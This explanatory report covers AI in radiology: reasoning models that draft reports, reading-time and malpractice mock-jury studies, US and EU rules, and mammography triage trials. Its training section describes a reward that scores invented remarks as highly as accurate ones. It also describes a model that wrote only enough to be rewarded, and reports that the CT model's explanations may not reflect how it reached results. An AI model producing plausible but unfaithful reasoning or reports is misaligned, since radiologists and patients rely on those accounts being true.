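But the experiment can't show that the reasoning saved the 3 minutes. The radiologists always used it last, after reading the same X-ray twice and dictating a report on it. The reasoning also came with a draft report, so nobody knows how fast they would have been with the draft alone. The results for normal X-rays suggest that the draft mattered more. The radiologists saved no time on these, and Myronenko and colleagues attribute this to the templates hospital systems already provide for normal reports,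 which leave little to write.

The reasoning was also long enough that the radiologists probably skimmed it or went straight to the draft. The developers aimed for roughly 600 to 700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 500 words. Reading that much carefully takes around two minutes, which would have left half a minute to look at the X-ray and edit the report.

NVIDIA's researchers repeated the test with CT scans in *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists read five chest and five abdominal scans, first without AI and then with the reasoning and draft. Their average reported time fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. The test had no condition with a list alone, and the researchers acknowledge that memory and the fixed order may have influenced the result. In both tests, NVIDIA evaluated its own model and did not measure whether the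 final reports were correct.

The CT readers mostly disagreed that the AI had identified a finding they had missed, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5. They had just read the scan carefully, so checking the draft largely meant comparing it with what they remembered. Someone who opens a new scan and a draft at the same time can't do that. In all 20 responses, the readers strongly agreed that they would re-examine the scan if the AI's findings differed from theirs, so the draft could save much less time on a day with many differences.

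### How a model learns to write convincing reasons

The chest X-ray model's sentences need checking one by one because of how it was trained. NVIDIA's researchers had only about 100 X-rays for which radiologists had explained their thinking aloud. They used these as examples for another language model, which rewrote 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style, expanding each from a paragraph or two to a page or more.

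In the example Myronenko and colleagues print, the original report lists a small pneumothorax, a chest tube, some fluid, a possible partial collapse of the lung and an enlarged heart, and says the left side is clear. It doesn't mention the bones or the windpipe, but the rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open and that the ribs, collarbones and shoulder blades have no fractures. These statements may be true, but the language model had no image to base them on. A model trained on such text can learn that reports normally include "no fractures" without learning to look for fractures.

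In the next stage of training, the model generated many answers for each X-ray and received a reward for each:

$$r = r_{\text{cor}} \times r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{len}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cor}}$ is the number of abnormalities that appear in both the model's final list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The last term, $r_{\text{len}}$, penalizes answers shorter than 400 tokens. Suppose the reference list contains an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, and the model lists both plus pneumonia. Two of the three abnormalities appear in both lists, so $r_{\text{cor}} = 0.67$. If the answer is only 300 tokens long, the penalty is $(300 - 400)/400 = -0.25$, and the reward drops to 0.42.

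This formula does not measure whether the reasoning is true. If the list is right, an answer with an invented remark about the collarbones scores as high as one with accurate remarks. The formula includes a length penalty because, without it, the model learned to stop writing once its list was correct, leaving out the normal findings that radiologists also report. The penalty makes the text look more like a thorough reading, but it also gives the radiologist more to check.

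Myronenko and colleagues say that the CT model can produce findings the image doesn't support, and that its explanations may not reflect how it reached a result. They tested its draft reports on 3,630 chest CTs from a collection they hadn't used for training. A program extracted 16 kinds of abnormality from the drafts and compared them with labels derived from the original reports. On average across the 16 kinds, the drafts mentioned about half of the abnormalities present, and about half of those they mentioned were correct.

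The labels are imperfect, and some of the missed abnormalities may have been minor. Still, this result is very different from that of the test with two radiologists, who found almost no unsupported statements in the ten cases they read. It also shows that omissions can be as common as false statements, although only the false statements are visible in the draft.

The omission could be serious for a breathless patient whose doctor suspects a clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism). The model's published score implies that it detected about 7 of the 43 cases in a set of 86 scans from the US National Institutes of Health. Its designers built it for general reporting rather than for finding clots, but a draft covers the whole examination and doesn't show which parts are weak. The model also processes one cropped region at a time, so it can't report anything outside the crop, and NVIDIA's team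 didn't systematically give it earlier scans for comparison.

### Accepting more drafts over time

Hong and colleagues' study of AI drafts for chest X-rays resembles daily work more closely than a test with ten cases. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per X-ray, and radiologists accepted more of the drafts over time. As with the falling rejection rate for pulmonary embolism alerts, this may mean that radiologists learned when the drafts were reliable, or that they checked them less closely.

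One way to tell these apart would be to insert known errors, both false statements and omissions, into some of the drafts under safe conditions and count how many remain in the signed reports. If radiologists corrected nearly all the false statements but few of the omissions, that would suggest they were proofreading the draft rather than reading the image.

Radiologists' ratings of whether a draft is acceptable don't measure how much work it takes to check. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a study by Hwang and colleagues and a commentary by Wu and Seo, who place AI models of this standard between residents and board-certified radiologists. Senior radiologists already correct residents' drafts, but with residents they can learn who tends to miss fractures, and they can ask what made a resident suspect pneumonia. Wu and Seo call for robust safeguards,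 including safety protocols and standardised evaluation.

Drafts might be quicker to check if each sentence were linked to a place on the image. A radiologist could click on "6 mm nodule" and jump to the right slice. The results for text and heatmaps together give some reason to think this would help. Links would do little for "no pulmonary embolism", because that sentence refers to every artery in both lungs. In NVIDIA's system, radiologists recording their reasoning could draw a box on the image for each remark, but the team trained the chest X-ray model without the boxes and left them for future work.

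## Liability and rules on independent reading

Even if software gave a sound reason for every result, radiologists would still have to do much of the reading themselves, because those reasons would cover only what the software reported and patients can sue over anything the radiologist missed. In an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. An experiment with mock jurors suggests that radiologists who read a scan without AI first are safer from such claims. US regulators also advise manufacturers to warn radiologists against relying on the software's output alone.

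### A missed bleed and two ways of reading

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein and colleagues had 282 people judge an invented malpractice case. In the case, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain CT to check for bleeding. AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no evidence of a bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen a bleed. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage and sued the radiologist.

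The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the CT once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read the CT first without AI, then again with the AI result. Participants then answered yes or no when asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

Among those who learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) among those who learned of two readings (p = 0.0002). These counts give a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

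The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same harm. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, but the experiment didn't examine their reasons. It also can't show whether they responded to the number of readings or to the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI result. If the early opinion mattered more, a shorter first reading might protect the radiologist just as well.

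An earlier experiment by the same team, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), tested whether AI makes jurors harsher. More than 1,300 people judged similar cases. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the brain bleed case involved no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. The 52.9% for two readings is close to the result without AI, so reading first without AI may remove most of the extra blame, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

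Neither experiment tested an AI that explained its result. An explanation might help the radiologist find the bleed, which would prevent a lawsuit. But if she still rejected the flag, a clear written explanation could make her look worse in court than an unexplained flag would.

### Reading time against legal exposure

In the *American Journal of Managed Care* interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a likely trade-off for practices, in which reading twice will take longer but will reduce a radiologist's liability when she misses something. He leaves each practice to decide how to balance the two.

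A second look adds time to every scan that gets one, but the legal benefit applies to far fewer scans. In the three older studies that timed a second look, it added 22 to 33 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 head CTs would take more than eight extra hours. The legal benefit measured in the experiment arises only when the AI flags a real bleed, the radiologist misses it anyway, and the patient is harmed and sues.

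Reading first without AI may also help the radiologist's legal defence more than it helps the patient. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who had already formed an opinion followed the AI's predictions about as much as those who had not. If that holds in practice, a hospital could spend the extra time and improve its legal position without reducing the number of missed bleeds.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong adds no reading time for radiologists. In the 2025 experiment, half the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. That fell to a third among participants who also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Bernstein says that error rates also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. Almost four in five of the bleeding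 tool's flags in the US veterans' programme were false, and telling jurors this would help them understand why a radiologist might dismiss a flag.

Fear of lawsuits can also push radiologists to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if disagreeing with the AI is too risky, patients face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. His team's chest X-ray experiment offers some support, since radiologists recommended slightly more unnecessary CTs when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images.

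A permanent record gives radiologists a reason to write down why they rejected a result. Azeem Alam, a radiology registrar in London, gave an example in EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, a report on a panel discussion in April 2026. He said that a lung nodule tool may find one true nodule and nine false ones, and that his clinical director wants radiologists to explain why each false one is false. He said they end up ignoring the tools altogether. Even if the software explained its marks, a radiologist there would still have to document why they dismissed the nine false ones.

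*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. Three worried about how AI would change the ways they limit legal risk, and one didn't know how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect a lawsuit.

### How far mock juries can predict verdicts

Bernstein and colleagues' participants read a short account and answered a yes-or-no question. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses from both sides and must reach a verdict together. If the experiment's percentages held for a jury of twelve, about nine jurors would initially side against the radiologist who read the images once and about six against the one who read them twice, though discussion could widen or close that gap.

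A real trial would also examine facts the scenario left out, such as how visible the bleed was. If an expert witness said that any competent radiologist would have seen it, a second reading might not count as evidence of care.

The question put to jurors also matters. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 online participants divided the fault for harm involving AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third gave the AI some of the blame. When told that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often shifted its share to the victim and the user. Bernstein and colleagues asked only about the radiologist, so participants couldn't say if they mainly blamed the hospital or the manufacturer.

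Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that an older mock-jury study by Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine. This finding can be reconciled with the idea that AI increases a doctor's legal risk if jurors are lenient towards doctors who follow the AI and harsh towards those who reject a correct result.

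Actual verdicts would be better evidence, but they are hard to get because, according to Penn State's account, most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest take years. Lawyers presumably settle partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes could matter even in cases that never reach trial. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the order of reading affects how lay people assign blame, but weak evidence about how often a radiologist would lose in court.

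### What the rules require

Device regulations mostly bind manufacturers. The table shows what four sets of rules and guidance require of the software and of the radiologist.

| Rule | Software | Radiologist | Reason for each result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rule for medical image analysers | Tests showing that readers do better with it, and a label describing how to read with it | No direct duty | No |
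| FDA guidance on detection software (not binding) | A warning against relying on its output alone | No direct duty, but the warning calls for a full reading | No |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Must let the professional review the basis of its advice | No direct duty | The closest to one, but software that analyses images can't qualify |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Output that users can interpret, and a design that allows human oversight | Duties fall mainly on the hospital | No general requirement |

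### Labels and the order of reading

The US rule for medical image analysers, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers software that marks possible abnormalities on mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. According to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, these devices aren't intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. The manufacturer must describe the intended reading protocol in the label and show in tests that readers perform better when they follow the instructions. The rule doesn't prescribe second-reader or concurrent use.

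In effect, the manufacturer chooses the order of reading and then has to justify it. Suppose a company tests its mammography software only as a second reader, which is how radiologists at Urbanside used theirs. A hospital that shows the software's marks during the first reading would be using it in a way the tests didn't cover.

The label must also describe the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, and the situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality. This information could make a radiologist wary of marks on a blurred X-ray, but it doesn't explain why the software marked a particular spot.

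In 2022, the FDA published guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they can sell software that detects abnormalities on colon CT, lung CT and chest X-rays. The guidance suggests a warning that users should not rely solely on the output but should perform a "full systematic review and interpretation of the entire patient dataset". It also recommends training users on typical examples of the software's correct marks, false marks and misses.

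A radiologist who follows that warning can't save time by letting AI reduce how much of the scan she searches. She can save time only if the AI's marks make a full search quicker. This is true even if the label permits concurrent use, because the warning concerns how much of the scan she reads, not when she sees the marks.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, even on manufacturers, and it doesn't set the standard of care in a malpractice case. But a patient's lawyer could still ask why a radiologist ignored a warning in the manual.

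### An exemption that image software can't use

US law contains a test that resembles a right to an explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The statute, as published on GovInfo, requires that exempt software let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient.

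The exemption excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) counts even measuring a suspected nodule or determining its location as analysing an image. A nodule tool therefore remains a medical device however well it explains its marks. Because the test is only a condition for avoiding device regulation, failing it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to add reasons.

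In one example from the guidance, a program takes the findings a radiologist has written and proposes a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which she then revises. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such a program if it meets the other conditions. A program that produces the findings from the image itself remains a regulated device. NVIDIA's draft reports would belong in the second group, while GPT-4.1's suggestions based on readers' own descriptions of brain MRI scans are closer to the first.

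For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant patient information, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient helps professionals. This comes close to requiring a reason for each result, although developers may meet the statutory test in other ways.

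The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the test, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. In the mock jury's case, for example, doctors had to decide quickly whether to give the patient t-PA, so even a text-only program advising them would probably fail.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. The duties don't apply to such software yet. The law firm Cobalt says they were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and official guidelines are unfinished. The regulation that made this change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

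Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" imply that some systems may have no such ability. A location mark with good instructions might therefore be enough to comply, though the unfinished standards could require more.

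Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. A radiologist can override a nodule mark without knowing why the software made it, so this article doesn't clearly require a reason for each result either.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by an individual decision a right to an explanation, so here the right belongs to the patient, not the radiologist. It applies to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, rather than to medical devices as such. The list includes emergency patient triage, but it isn't clear whether this covers software that reorders a radiology worklist.

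Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, usually the hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article doesn't require radiologists to read a scan before they see the AI result. But the hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions for using the system. If those instructions specify second-reader use, the hospital will have to make sure from August 2028 that radiologists read each scan first, even if the software explains every mark.

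## Workflows that leave fewer results to check

A hospital can organise work so that radiologists check fewer results, instead of explaining every AI result to them. Almost all the evidence comes from breast screening. Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, a joint review called *arbitration* or consensus determines whether to recall the woman for more tests. AI can replace some of these readings. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, it cut the number of readings by 44% with no sign that more cancers went undetected. The time saved is probably less than 44%, because the remaining readings tend to be harder and, in some workflows, disagreements with the AI lead to more arbitration.

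### Three ways to divide the work

In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that radiologists and software should stop doing the same task side by side. They propose three arrangements, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025):

- *AI first:* the software does preparatory work, such as collecting the patient's history from the electronic record, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
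- *Doctor first:* the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the software then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation:* the AI handles routine cases alone, and radiologists read the ambiguous or critical ones.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its valid findings. If either the radiologist or the AI handles each task or case alone, the radiologist doesn't have to weigh the software's opinion against her own. Agarwal and colleagues favoured delegating whole cases for much the same reason.

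The first two arrangements make results easier to check, but only case allocation leaves the radiologist with no result to check. The software might show that the breathless patient had surgery last month, which the radiologist can confirm in the record within seconds. If the software drafts a report from findings the radiologist has just made, she already knows what the report should contain.

A workflow in which no radiologist sees some of the scans is the hardest to defend. A radiologist can't reasonably be held responsible for a scan she never saw, so the hospital or the manufacturer would have to take responsibility for a missed cancer, and neither may want to. The software could also miss something it wasn't designed to find, such as a broken rib, and nobody would notice until the patient came back.

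Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim that software is ready for all this. They want pilot programmes that report failures as well as successes, and Rajpurkar suggests having independent bodies certify the systems, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They would also let hospitals mix the arrangements, such as having AI review X-rays overnight in a trauma centre while radiologists lead during the day. That would relieve the night shift, but an injury the AI misses can harm the patient before morning.

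### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a form of case allocation that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested on old mammograms. For each mammogram, the AI estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. If it is low, the AI's estimate is used alone, and the woman is recalled only if the probability of cancer is above a threshold.

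The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty, as HealthDay reports, and chose the *entropy* of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability $p$, entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is highest, at 1, when $p$ is 50%, and falls to about 0.08 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. It depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is confidently wrong still counts as certain.

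The study used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. It used half of the examinations to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI's results counted as certain for 38% of the examinations, so radiologists would have needed to read only the other 62%. Recalls would have fallen from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, and detected cancers from 6.7 to 6.6.

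The AI would have missed one of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist had also rated her mammogram normal, but the second had not, and arbitration led to a recall.

The AI would have made about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom says that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review the AI's recalls too. On these figures, radiologists would read only four or five extra mammograms per 1,000, compared with about 380 that nobody has to read.

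The results come from a simulation on mammograms that radiologists had already read, so they can't show how radiologists would perform once the AI had removed the clearest cases. Radiologists might pay closer attention or tire sooner. If the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the radiologists had not recalled, she had no further tests, so a small cancer would count as a false alert unless it was diagnosed later. The study also didn't measure how much reading time the method would save, and Verboom wants a prospective trial to find out.

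She also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers may not apply to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. There, the AI would often replace the only radiologist rather than a pair.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a more cautious division of work, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, 2026). One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

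Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Recalls were about 8% more frequent with AI, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1% fewer to 17% more). Women recalled with AI were more likely to have cancer than women recalled without it.

The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just within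 that limit. The result makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is much better evidence than a faster reading time, because any cancers that radiologists missed by looking less carefully should have turned up as interval cancers. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the single readings together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

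These results came from the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that had reported by then, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with about a million examinations, but only two of the studies were prospective. Triage cut first readings by 44 to 70% and recalls by 11% without reducing the number of cancers found. Replacing the second reader with AI kept cancer detection about the same, but its effect on recalls varied.

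### Fewer readings, but slower ones

MASAI mostly removed second readings of low-scoring mammograms, which are probably the quickest to do. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 mammograms have low scores and take 20 seconds each to read, while the other 100 take 60 seconds each. Reading every mammogram twice takes 48,000 seconds over 2,000 readings. If only one radiologist reads the low-scoring ones, readings fall 45% to 1,100, but the time falls only 37.5% to 30,000 seconds.

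Hovda, Holen and Hofvind's *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) reports a median reading time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 in Norway's screening programme, so a minority of slow readings takes up much of the total reading time.

Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of breast radiologists' work. Hovda and colleagues estimated that it takes up 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time positions at Norway's breast centres, even allowing a generous one minute per reading. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, or about 4.5% of the radiologists' total work.

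More recalls could cancel the saving, because assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. They estimate that an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would require 4.6 more full-time positions, which exceeds the 3.3 that AI saves. The saving disappears at a recall rate of about 4.9%. An 8% relative increase, as in MASAI, would require only about half a position more.

### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

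If AI replaces the second reader, somebody has to settle its disagreements with the first. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers did this for past mammograms from two London centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrates every recall.

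Nobody timed these arbitrations. Warren and colleagues assumed that each takes five times as long as a single reading, and they report that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. But applying the same assumption to their published counts gives reductions of about 33% and 34%.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the use of the same Google software at five UK screening services. Readings before arbitration fell by 46%, arbitrations rose by 60%, and total time fell by 32%, again assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. In Norway, a consensus discussion takes just over two minutes and involves two or three radiologists, so it uses about eight times as much radiologist time as the average reading. At that ratio, the simulated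 saving would drop to about 25%. It would disappear if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading.

The extra arbitration also undid much of the AI's benefit. Before arbitration, the first radiologist or the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. In all, the readers overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, though they also rejected 2,307 incorrect ones.

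The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the AI hadn't marked the right place, so a reader who checked the mark had good reason to reject it. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers saw no change since an earlier mammogram, which the software doesn't analyse, or couldn't see why the AI had recommended a recall. They recommend clearer reasons and a confidence value for each mark, among other changes.

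A workflow with fewer readings can still need explanations, but only for disputed cases, which limits the time radiologists spend reading explanations.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) timed a similar check in Grampian, Scotland. Two readers first assessed the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the AI's results. The AI then flagged 1,345 women they hadn't recalled, and readers looked at these mammograms again. This second look took at most 30 seconds in 63% of cases and at most a minute in about 90%. Readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 additional cancers. They dismissed more than half of the other flags because the breast looked the same on earlier mammograms.

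The reviews were done in addition to the ordinary readings, and De Vries and colleagues calculate that they raised the workload by 6%. The researchers still conclude that this use of AI doesn't increase overall reading time, because most of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. The reviews took about 12 hours in total, estimated from the midpoint of each time range, and each involved two or three readers.

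### Where to set the threshold

The software in Grampian flagged a mammogram when its score passed a threshold. De Vries and colleagues calculated what a stricter threshold would have done:

| | Threshold used | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews | 1,345 | 896 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 122 | 90 |

Finding the last cancer took more work than the averages suggest. The lower threshold added 449 reviews and about ten recalls to find one more cancer. At an average of 32 seconds each, the reviews took four hours for each reader present. If a recall takes an hour to assess, as in Norway, the recalls took about ten more hours. A screening programme may well think one more cancer is worth that time, but the same hours could go to patients waiting for a diagnosis.

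Setting the AI score below which nobody reads a mammogram involves a similar choice. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied AI scores from 1 to 10 to 122,969 past examinations in Norway. Double reading had found 610 cancers per 100,000 examinations. The simulation estimated that treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal would halve the reading and still find 600 per 100,000. Reading only the examinations with a score of 10 would find an estimated 530.

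An older test gave a less favourable result. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, halving the reading workload excluded 7% of the examinations with cancer, and a 17% reduction excluded 1%. Its mammograms included far more cancers than ordinary screening, so the difference needn't mean the software has improved.

A hospital can't simply copy a threshold that worked elsewhere. When Kelly and colleagues ran their software in the background at two London services, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had chosen the threshold using mammograms from 2016, and the machines, the patients and the readers' habits had changed since then. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been acting as a second reader, most of those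 extra recalls would have gone to arbitration.

### What a hospital needs before it relies on either

A hospital that relies on AI explanations needs evidence that radiologists with explanations reject more wrong results, or check results faster without accepting more errors. Researchers can test this on a few hundred scans if the AI is wrong on enough of them. The AI doesn't need to be extremely accurate, because a radiologist still decides every case.

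If nobody reads the scans that the AI clears, those results depend entirely on its accuracy, and an explanation doesn't help because nobody sees it. The hospital has to test the software on its own scanners and patients, watch for changes like those in London, and follow up the patients it sent home. It also needs radiologists to read the examinations that the software can't process, about 7% of the total in Kelly and colleagues' retrospective study.

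Radiologists could reread a random sample of the cleared mammograms, but the sample would have to be large. If they reread 3,000 and found no missed cancer, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained a cancer they would recognise, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 5\%$. Cancers that radiologists also can't see would be found only in the years that follow.

The hospital also needs permission to leave scans unread. Hovda and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, might allow this for low-risk mammograms, depending on what counts as oversight. Single reading, as in MASAI, avoids the problem because a radiologist still reads every scan.

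Screening suits these workflows because there is only one question to answer, and the answer is usually no. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated a similar division of work for liver cancer and cut the workload by 54.5%. A chest CT for a breathless patient raises many questions, about clots, nodules, the heart and the bones. If software could answer each of ten independent questions with certainty on 90% of scans, it could answer all ten with certainty on only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of them, and a radiologist would have to read the rest.
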